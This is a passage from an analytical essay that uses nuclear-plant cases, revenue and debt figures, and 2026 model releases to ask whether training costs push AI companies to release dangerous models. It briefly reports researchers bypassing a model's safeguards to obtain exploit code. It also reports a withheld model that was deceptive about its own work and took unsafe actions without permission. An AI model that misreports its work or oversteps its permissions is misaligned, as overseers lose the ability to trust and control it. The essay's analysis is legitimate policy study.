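People in large organisations can also hide or ignore bad news. Keil and colleagues describe a "mum effect", in which staff hide problems from their superiors, and a "deaf effect", in which superiors ignore problems they are told about. They therefore count a project as escalating if anyone in the organisation had the bad news, whether or not it reached the person in charge.

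### Does hindsight make persistence look worse?

People who know a project failed tend to think the failure was predictable. Researchers looking for examples of escalation also tend to pick famous failures. Together these habits can make sensible persistence look like a mistake.

Suppose 100 projects run into trouble, and each needs another $40 million. Each has a 60% chance of bringing in $100 million, and otherwise it brings in nothing. Continuing all of them costs $4 billion and brings in $6 billion on average, so managers are right to continue. But about 40 projects will fail, and anyone who studies only those will see managers who seem to have ignored warnings and wasted about $1.6 billion.

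*The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) makes a similar point with a computer model of how managers decide whether to keep funding a project. In the model, spending continues past the point where benefits equal costs, even though none of the simulated managers makes an error. Real managers may still make errors, but the result means that a record of continued spending and eventual failure isn't enough to show that they did.

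Expo 86's $300 million loss isn't enough to determine whether British Columbia made a mistake. Governments rarely hold world's fairs to make money, and often hope to renew a city or celebrate an anniversary. The loss might still be too much to pay for that, but the answer depends on how much the fair was worth to the province.

The objection weakens the case studies more than it does the merger data or the controlled experiments, which compare similar decisions instead of collecting failures. It is also weaker where failure would be catastrophic. A manager who continues 100 troubled software projects can make up for the 40 losses with the 60 successes, but a company that releases a series of dangerous models can't offset a disaster this way if the harm is large enough.

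### The Shoreham nuclear plant

The cases most like withholding a finished AI model are expensive projects that were completed but never put into normal use. The best documented is the Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced it in the mid-1960s and expected to spend at most $75 million and start producing electricity in 1973. Demand for power on the island was growing by more than 10% a year, and the federal government was urging utilities to build reactors.

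In 1968 LILCO raised the plant's planned output from 540 to 820 megawatts. A year later it proposed another reactor in a wealthier and more crowded area, then dropped the idea after local protests. The protesters stayed organised and began opposing Shoreham instead. Construction lasted from 1973 to 1984. By the late 1970s, low productivity and design changes ordered by federal regulators had pushed the estimated cost close to $2 billion. The final cost was between $5 billion and $6 billion.

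In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About 15,000 people demonstrated at Shoreham that June, and police arrested 600 of them. More importantly, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to require operators to work out evacuation plans with state and local governments. This gave those governments something close to a veto over whether a finished plant could run, a decision they had little say in under the rules when LILCO began building.

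They had a strong reason to use it, because anyone leaving Long Island by road has to go west through New York City, at least 60 miles from the plant. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that the county could not safely evacuate residents after a serious accident. Mario Cuomo, the newly elected governor, ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored.

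LILCO finished the plant the following year and received permission in 1985 to test it at up to 5% of full power. That year LILCO also took almost two weeks to restore electricity to the whole island after a hurricane, which damaged confidence in its competence. The Chernobyl disaster followed in 1986. Opposition to the plant among Long Islanders rose from 43% in 1981 to 74% in 1986. LILCO unsuccessfully asked Congress for a law to get around the local refusal.

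In February 1989 Cuomo and LILCO announced a deal to close Shoreham, and they signed a final agreement in May. LILCO later sold the plant for one dollar to a new public body, the Long Island Power Authority. Customers would cover most of the cost through a 3% surcharge on their electricity bills for 30 years. Taking the reactor apart cost another $186 million, and LILCO paid a utility in Philadelphia $50 million to take the fuel.

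Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, took Shoreham as support for their view that the causes of escalation change over time. They also used it to develop a theory of how such episodes end. The company continued the project for more than two decades, through rising costs, protests and two nuclear accidents elsewhere, until a negotiated agreement with the state ended it.

LILCO had spent billions on the plant, but much of that money was not yet a sunk cost for the company, which gave it a reason to persist. Regulators normally let a utility charge customers for a plant only once it is in service. If LILCO had abandoned the plant without a deal, its shareholders and lenders could have borne most of the loss, whereas opening it would have let the company recover much of the money. The deal gave LILCO another way to recover it. For Long Island as a whole, the money was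 gone whether or not the plant opened, and all that remained to be settled was how the loss would be divided.

LILCO's hopes of opening the plant were reasonable. In April 1989, between the announcement and the final agreement, federal regulators granted Shoreham a licence to run at full power. The company then gave up the plant anyway, which suggests that the settlement mattered at least as much as the veto.

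### Zwentendorf and Kalkar

Austria completed its only nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, in 1978. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported the plant but put it to a referendum that November, and voters rejected it by fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The owners, a group of publicly owned utilities, kept the plant ready until 1985, hoping Austrians would change their minds.

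The reactor at Kalkar, in western Germany, was a fast breeder, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. It was finished in 1985 at a cost of around 7 billion marks, much of it from the federal government. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia had approved earlier stages of the work but refused the final permission to load the fuel. The federal government continued to support the reactor until 1991, when the government and the companies involved gave up.

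| Plant | Who prevented its use | Who bore most of the loss | Time from completion to final abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreham | State and county governments | Electricity customers | 5 years |
| Zwentendorf | Voters and parliament | Publicly owned utilities | 7 years |
| Kalkar | State government | Taxpayers and utilities | 6 years |

### Why the owners gave up

In all three cases, someone outside the project could block it. The owners wanted to run their plants and probably would have if they alone had decided. The people who blocked them had not built the plants, and many lived nearby. An AI company that decides for itself whether to release a model faces no comparable obstacle. The section "Deciding before the money is spent" covers whether it should.

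The owners also didn't have to bear the whole loss. The clearest case is Shoreham, where LILCO stopped fighting once customers had agreed, through the state, to pay most of the bill. This removed the company's strongest reason to continue, but it made residents who had opposed the plant from the start pay for it. It could also encourage other companies to take on risky projects if they expect a similar rescue. An AI company that withholds a model has no captive customers to whom a regulator can pass the cost.

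New leadership seems to have mattered less. Cuomo had just taken office and had no earlier support for Shoreham to defend, and Richard Kessel, who led the authority that took over the plant, had campaigned against the plant. But LILCO's new chairman, who took over in 1984, kept trying to open it for another five years. This fits Ross and Staw's idea that an organisation can stay committed after the people who began a project have gone. In Austria the leader didn't change. Kreisky lost the referendum, accepted the result and won a larger majority the next year. Because the voters had decided, he could abandon the plant without having to say he had been wrong to build it.

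### How far the comparison goes

These three plants are famous because nobody used them, so they can't show how often finished projects stay closed. Most completed reactors went into operation, including some that faced similar opposition. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was finished in 1986. Neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in evacuation planning, but federal regulators licensed the plant, and it began commercial operation in 1990. Seabrook had its state government's support, which Shoreham lacked, but comparing two plants can't establish that this explains the different outcomes.

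An idle nuclear plant is also expensive to keep, because its owner has to pay for guards, maintenance and skilled staff. Each year of delay therefore adds to the pressure for a final decision. A company storing an AI model faces no such pressure, so it may never have to decide whether to release it. The owners of Zwentendorf waited seven years for public opinion to change, and an AI company could wait for a new chief executive or a more permissive government.

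LILCO also had no private use for Shoreham, while an AI company can keep using a withheld model internally. That should make withholding a model an easier decision than LILCO's, but harder to enforce. A model can be copied in hours, whereas a reactor stays in one place, where its neighbours can see whether it is running. Outsiders may have no way to tell whether a company is still running a model it has withheld from the public.

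## How training costs create pressure from future revenue and debts

The Long Island Lighting Company kept trying to open Shoreham partly because it could charge customers for a working plant but not for an idle one. Similarly, a company with a finished AI model earns revenue from it only if customers can use it, and the company may have promised payments that it hopes to cover with that revenue. A rational decision-maker counts both the revenue and the payments because they are in the future. They could explain why companies release expensive models even if sunk costs influence nobody at those companies.

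### What a finished model can earn

Serving a finished model costs much less than customers pay for it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion serving its customers, or about 15 cents per dollar of sales, according to *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The other 85 cents had to cover staff, sales and research, but a company pays most of those costs whether or not it releases a particular model. If it withholds the model, it gives up nearly all of the extra revenue and saves little.

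New models also seem to drive growth. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. The company attributed the rise to new models and products that increased use of its services, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Companies forecast this revenue before they spend anything. If a company trains a model only when it expects to earn back the cost, it will spend $5 billion only on a model it expects to bring in at least that much. High expected revenue would then cause both the high spending and the pressure to release.

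### The cost of waiting

A company that expects to release a model eventually might still resist a two-month delay for more tests. Dean Ball, a policy writer who was the main drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, explained why in a June 2026 statement reproduced by Willison (2026). He argued that companies recoup much of a leading model's cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins shrink, so "every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" in which they can make their finances work.

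Ball was objecting to government limits on who could use new models, at the time Anthropic's Fable 5 was suspended (see "What AI companies have done with finished models"). He had also just announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new policy team. He said in a podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he would keep an independent public voice. OpenAI still stood to gain from fewer delays, which is a reason to check his argument but doesn't make it wrong.

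The statement gives no figures, so here is an invented example. Suppose a model could earn a profit of $1 billion this month, and that the profit on offer falls by 25% each month as rivals improve. This fall follows the calendar, so it happens whether or not the company has released the model. If the company releases the model now, its total profit in billions of dollars will be:

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 4

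A two-month delay loses the first two terms, a total of $1.75 billion. A delay of n months loses 4 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ) billion dollars.

| Delay | Profit lost | Share of the $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1.00 billion | 25% |
| 2 months | $1.75 billion | 44% |
| 3 months | $2.31 billion | 58% |
| 6 months | $3.29 billion | 82% |

The company would lose the same amounts whether training had cost $50 million or $5 billion.

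Two months of tests could still be worth the company's $1.75 billion loss. If a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, as in the earlier worked example, the tests would need to lower the chance of disaster by more than 1.75 percentage points. But a company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would want a reduction of 17.5 points before it agreed to wait. The company's loss also overstates what everyone else loses, because some customers would spend the money on a rival's model instead.

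The example depends heavily on the assumption that profits fall as time passes, even before the model is released. If they started to fall only after release, a delay would postpone the $4 billion without shrinking it. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting two months would then cost about $63 million, less than a twentieth of the example's figure. The actual cost is probably between the two. Rivals improve their models on their own schedules, but as Denain and Wu point out, they can also learn from a model once they have access to it.

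The revenue window and the sunk cost effect lead to different predictions if a rival releases a clearly better model while the company is still testing its own. The company can then expect much less profit from its model, so it has less reason to hurry. But it has spent just as much on training, so a sunk cost effect would be as strong as before.

### How short the window is

There is little public evidence on how long a model brings in revenue. Anthropic's accounts give some evidence that prices fall quickly. Price cuts on new versions of its models and discounts in customers' contracts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Competition may have forced the price cuts, but the $600 million also includes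 discounts that Anthropic gave in return for long contracts.

Customers may be more loyal than Ball's argument implies. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's "net revenue retention" was about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. If customers stay with a company, it can delay one model and still sell them the next. But they may have stayed because Anthropic kept releasing better models.

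It is also unclear whether models earn back what they cost to develop. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by $13.9 billion. It spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and after staff and other costs it made an operating loss of $693 million. But this result combines sales of existing models with spending on new ones. Suppose a model cost $2 billion to develop and earns $4 billion in its first year, while the company spends $7 billion on its successor. The model has earned twice its cost, but the company loses $3 billion that year.

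Development costs are sunk once a model is finished, so whether the model earns them back should matter only to the people deciding whether to fund the next one.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Payments that a company already owes could add to the pressure. Anthropic's are unusually well documented because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. An amended version dated 10 November lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045.

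The total covers more than firm orders for the next few years. An amendment from eight days earlier put it at $895.4 billion, counting purchases and leases, including leases that had not begun and deals Anthropic signed after September. About $213.8 billion of that came from contracts that Anthropic could end or that depended on conditions still to be met. The total left out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might pay under contracts with no fixed price. Press reports on the original prospectus gave lower figures, partly because they counted fewer kinds of contract. Kahn put future purchases of cloud computing at $475 billion or more, and the total with leased chips at up to $750 billion.

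Most of these commitments differ from a loan. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing capacity even if it leaves the capacity idle, but it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic can use the capacity for any of its models.

If a company will make a payment whether or not it releases a model, that payment is as irrelevant to the release decision as a sunk cost. Executives who say they must release a model because they have bills to pay are mistaken if the company can pay those bills without the release.

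Such payments matter when the company may need revenue from a release to make them. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that failing to meet some obligations could put it in default on others. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks to humanity*, reports that lenders might then demand early repayment and Anthropic might lose access to computing. Terms like these can make a small shortfall very expensive. Suppose a company owes $3 billion this month and has only $2.9 billion. If missing the payment lets other lenders demand $10 billion at once, a release that brings in $100 million today is worth far more than $100 million to the company.

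Anthropic was far from this point in 2026. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what it had to pay over the next year. Those payments roughly equalled its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of its suppliers might rather renegotiate than see it fail, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also investors in Anthropic and customers for its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

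Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments in later years depends on growth. The commitments average more than $100 billion a year between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Many customers can cut their use or leave at short notice, and in June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of revenue still to come under signed contracts. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand is weak. If those forecasts are accurate, there is about a one in ten chance that growth will be even lower.

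### Safety and revenue in the prospectus

Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that commercial success could conflict with safety. It warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its business depends on having the most capable models, and it says their abilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safeguards. It also says it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

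The amendment of 2 November makes the conflict look closer, because Anthropic expects it may "imminently" reach a point, defined in its safety policy, at which AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. Rijo says this would trigger extra safety rules. Anthropic might then have to do more safety work just as its payments rise.

Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. These warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers can imagine a conflict between safety and revenue, but not which the company would put first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) describes the document as leaning towards business. In his reading, the company seems to be trying to sound normal, and to be playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to write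 that way, whatever it would do in practice.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out this duty on its first pages. The duty lets directors give up profit to withhold a dangerous model, but it doesn't specify how much.

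### When debt rewards a gamble

A company that might fail to pay its debts has a further reason to release a dangerous model. Its owners keep the gains if the release goes well, but its lenders bear much of the loss if it goes badly. Economists call this "risk shifting".

Suppose a firm will have $8 billion if it withholds a model. If it releases the model, it has an 80% chance of ending up with $9.5 billion and a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Releasing the model would leave the firm with $7.6 billion on average, so owners with no debts should withhold it.

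Now suppose the firm owes $9 billion. If it withholds the model, the lenders take all $8 billion and the owners get nothing. If it releases the model and all goes well, it repays the $9 billion and the owners keep $0.5 billion. The chance of that is 80%, so by releasing the model the owners gain $0.4 billion on average, while the lenders lose $0.8 billion.

The owners can gain even if the firm is able to pay its debts (all figures are averages in billions of dollars):

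| Debt | Owners get if firm withholds | Owners get if firm releases | Lenders get if firm withholds | Lenders get if firm releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 7.2 |

If the firm owed $4 billion, it could withhold the model, repay its lenders in full and have $4 billion left. But its owners would do better by gambling on a release, because a disaster would cost them only that $4 billion and the lenders would lose the rest. In this example, any debt above $2 billion makes gambling the better choice for the owners.

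Borrowing can therefore make training costs matter after training is over. Suppose two firms have each spent $9 billion on identical models. The first paid with money raised by selling shares, and the second with a loan it hasn't repaid. If each would have $8 billion after withholding its model, the first firm's owners should withhold it, but the second firm's owners gain by releasing it, even though the sunk costs are the same. The second firm's owners would have the same incentive to release the model if the firm had borrowed the $9 billion to build offices.

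Money from shareholders has less of this effect because the firm doesn't promise to pay it back. Shareholders own whatever is left after the firm pays its debts, and they can't force it into bankruptcy if little remains. New and old shareholders also gain and lose together, so they have no lenders to shift the risk to.

Borrowing can move a cost into the future. For example, an agreement with the chip company Broadcom lets Anthropic pay rent on leased chips with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, so $1 billion would grow in five years to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. If Anthropic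 used the chips for a training run, it could finish the run years before paying for it.

Lenders know about risk shifting and try to prevent it. They can charge risky borrowers more, as Broadcom does in a breach period, or set loan terms that limit what the borrower may do. These measures protect the lenders, but a lender sure of repayment has little reason to care about harm to anyone else.

Risk shifting is also a weak incentive for a company with a lot to lose. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could release a model with a 95% chance of gaining $4 billion and a 5% chance of losing everything. Without debts, its owners would lose about $46 billion on average by releasing it. They would gain on average only if the company owed more than $924 billion. Anthropic's commitments are nearly that large, but most of them are for computing that suppliers have yet to deliver, so they don't count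 as debt in this sense.

That could change if demand for AI fell sharply. A company's value can drop within months, while its contracts may require minimum payments for years. The company would then have the incentive to gamble while it was also short of money for safety work.

Even a company without debts can leave others to bear part of the damage it causes. If a firm with $8 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it can pay for at most $8 billion. The victims are much like unpaid lenders, except that they never agreed to the risk and couldn't charge interest for it.

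### Paying for the next model

AI companies have to pay for their next model while the current one is on sale. If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold each year, a company that spent $1 billion on its last training run will need $3.5 billion a year later to keep up. Withholding a finished model could leave it without the money to compete, even if it could pay all its existing debts.

The need to fund the next training run is easy to count twice when estimating the cost of a delay. Suppose a delay costs a company $1.75 billion in profit that it would have spent on its next run. If it can raise the same sum from investors on good terms, it can still do the research, and its loss is only the $1.75 billion. The need to fund the next run adds to the cost of delay only when outside money is scarce or expensive.

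Epoch AI examined Anthropic's finances in August 2026 and judged that a shortage of funding was unlikely to be the first limit on its growth in computing. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Smaller developers may face more financial pressure. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by Epoch AI's figures, although some belong to large technology groups that could support them.

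Investors' money can still depend on sales. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets, which the companies have kept secret. If Anthropic were close to missing a target, it could lose funding as well as sales by delaying a release. The pressure to release would be strongest just before the deadline and would disappear once Anthropic had met the target.

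A share sale can have a similar effect. Two days before its shares began trading in November, Anthropic was planning to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. Each extra dollar in the price would raise about $800 million, so news that week that it was holding back an important model could have cost the company a lot of money. The Associated Press reported that the final price was $83.

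After the sale, ordinary shareholders have little direct power over the company. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic chooses most of the company's directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. But shareholders can still sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money again and would reduce the wealth of employees who own shares. Investors had already seen revenue growth slow from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

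A company needs more than money to build its next model. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's main plan is to use its own models to build better ones, and the company says it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. A company can do this with a model it has withheld from the public, so wanting to get ahead in research is a reason to use a model internally, while needing to pay for that research is a reason to release it.

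### What weighs against release

The examples so far assume that a company earns nothing from a model it withholds and sells nothing in its place, but most leading companies already sell other models. If 40% of the new model's profit would come from customers who would otherwise pay for an older one, the two-month delay in the earlier example costs $1.05 billion instead of $1.75 billion. A start-up with only one product would lose the full $1.75 billion.

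Withholding a model also frees up computing capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. A company so short of capacity could use the chips set aside for the withheld model to serve customers with an older one, or rent fewer chips.

Limited release can also keep some of the revenue. Ball doubts that it would be enough, because nobody builds a $100 billion data centre to serve a hundred approved companies. That is a good argument against permanently limiting the release of every new model, but a weaker one against limiting the release of one dangerous model for a few months. Anthropic's largest customers are fairly few. In the year to September 2026, more than 1,900 each spent over $1 million, and about 250 of those spent over $10 million. Together they paid at least $4 billion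 and probably far more. A company could check who its largest customers were and how they planned to use the model.

Legal liability is a more direct deterrent, since a company that expects to pay for the damage will consider that cost when deciding whether to release a model. How much it expects to pay depends on whether victims can prove that the model caused the harm, whether courts hold the company responsible, and how much money it has. Liability should work best for harms that are easy to trace and small enough for the company to afford. It works worst for the largest disasters, which could bankrupt the company long before it had compensated everyone.

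Lost trust can cost a company money much faster than a court case. Services billed by use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers of those services could leave almost at once, without waiting for a contract to end. This puts pressure on a company to keep releasing better models, because it could lose its customers to a rival, but it also makes a harmful release expensive.

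Customers and courts can punish only harm that they notice and trace to the company. Revenue from a release starts within weeks, but a data theft might go unnoticed for a year, and an attacker may leave no sign of which model they used. Executives who discount distant or uncertain losses will therefore tend to favour release, as will those who expect to have left before the harm is discovered.

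## What AI companies have done with finished models

The sunk cost hypothesis predicts that if two finished models are equally dangerous and equally valuable to release, a company will release the more expensive one sooner, or with weaker safeguards. A single case can't show whether this happens. A company may release an expensive model simply because it expects a profit, and one that withholds an expensive model might have withheld a cheaper one for even longer.

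A case of withholding can still limit how strong the bias, λ, could be. Under the earlier formula for a biased company, withholding a model means that:

λ ≤ (pL − V) ÷ S

In the earlier worked example, a company that withheld its $20 billion model would have a λ of at most 0.1. Outsiders rarely know any of the four numbers on the right-hand side, so they can't calculate λ for real companies. Real cases can still show whether companies ever give up expensive models, and what else might explain their choices.

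### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published more about Claude Mythos Preview than companies usually do about a model they withhold. Its *System Card* (2026), a long safety report, says the model looked so capable during training that the company took a new precaution. Because the model might damage Anthropic's own systems, staff spent 24 hours checking an early version for harmful behaviour before employees across the company could use it. The early version passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

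In further tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and worked out how to exploit many of them, almost entirely without human help. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because attackers could use it to find and exploit such flaws.

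Anthropic offered a limited release instead. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

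Anthropic's rules didn't require any of this. According to a footnote in the safety report, the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (see "Deciding before the money is spent" for changes to it). Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. Executives who wanted an excuse to release the model could therefore have cited the policy.

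Anthropic has not disclosed what the model cost. Amodei once guessed that training a single model might cost more than $10 billion in 2026, according to the Marketing AI Institute, but that was a forecast about the industry. In July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Estimates of the sunk cost, S, could therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, even before counting the research behind the model.

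### Other reasons to hold it back

Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic was short of computing capacity. OpenAI competes with Anthropic for investors' money, so it had a motive to say this, but the explanation is plausible. Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests that it was expensive to run. General release might have taken scarce chips away from customers of other models. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* describes this kind of trade-off at cloud companies. V would then have been small, and Anthropic would have given up less than it seemed to by withholding the model.

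Others suspected that Anthropic's claim that the model was too dangerous to release was marketing. Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the company's valuation jumped after it made the claim. A company can benefit from such a claim whether or not it is true.

The danger was real, though. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about two months. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by early May, security tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. The test results support Anthropic's account of what such models could do, but they also mean that withholding Mythos Preview kept these abilities scarce for only a short time.

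These explanations are compatible, since a company could be worried about cyberattacks, short of chips and pleased with the publicity all at once. The more it had to gain from withholding the model, the less its decision shows about whether it can resist pressure to release a model because of money already spent.

### The release of Fable 5

On 28 May, Anthropic said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would release Mythos-level models within weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On 2 June, it gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general access to Mythos-level capabilities would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

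The two statements can be consistent, although the timing looks suspicious. Fable 5 shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, an updated version of Mythos Preview that went only to selected partners, but it did not give the public Mythos-level help with cybersecurity. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened each request to Fable 5, and many questions about hacking, biology and chemistry went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* explains. Anthropic had still not found a way to stop attackers while allowing legitimate security work, so it blocked much of both.

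The sunk cost hypothesis predicts earlier release or weaker safeguards for an expensive model. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its model's safeguards. It described them as its strongest yet, and some users complained that they blocked too much. An executive might well fund this extra work to avoid wasting a costly model, but an executive who thought only about future sales might do the same.

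Anthropic had plenty of future revenue to consider. Its annual revenue rate had passed $47 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. OpenAI was already selling a model with similar abilities. Marcus thought Anthropic had added some guardrails and pushed the product out. His suspicion is reasonable, but a commercial motive isn't a sunk cost effect.

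It is also unclear how to count the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview and 15 weeks after first using it internally, but Mythos Preview itself never became generally available. Anthropic has not said how much of that model's training went into the new models. If most of it carried over, the company delayed using its investment by a few months. If it trained Fable 5 largely from scratch, it gave up on selling Mythos Preview to the public.

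Access to the less restricted line has stayed limited. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic offers that model only to vetted security specialists and life scientists. Prices start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality quickly, so it cut off all customers' access to both models. Its other models stayed available.

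Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that such a narrow weakness did not justify recalling the product, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

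Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). This resembles the situation the sunk cost hypothesis describes, in which a company keeps an expensive model on sale despite a warning. But Anthropic may have refused because it thought the warning was wrong. It later tested other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller one, could produce the same demonstration. If that finding is correct, leaving Fable 5 on sale added almost nothing to the danger, and a company without sunk cost bias would also have refused.

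Some of Anthropic's financial interests gave it reason not to defy the government. Bove points out that open hostility, or fear that officials might switch off the company's models again, could have hindered its share sale.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts, although it also interrupted more harmless programming work. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after losing it (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). As at the Shoreham nuclear plant, an outside authority stopped the owner from using something it had already paid for, so the episode doesn't show how Anthropic would have weighed the danger against its spending if the choice had been its own.

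### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

Faced with similar dangers, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company restricted only a separate version with fewer safeguards, which went to vetted security teams.

This is the closest comparison available, since two leading models with similar hacking abilities were released in the same month under different terms. If Mythos Preview cost more to train, as its price might suggest, then the company with the more expensive model was more cautious, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But a high price can also reflect high running costs or a lack of competition, and neither company has disclosed its model's training cost. The companies also differed in how much they trusted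 their safeguards and how many chips they had for customers.

In late June, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said the government had requested the limit and that it planned a general release within weeks. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. As with Fable 5, the main pressure to wait came from outside the company.

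OpenAI itself decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned, and announced the decision on 28 September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had been due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, in October. It was better than earlier models at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

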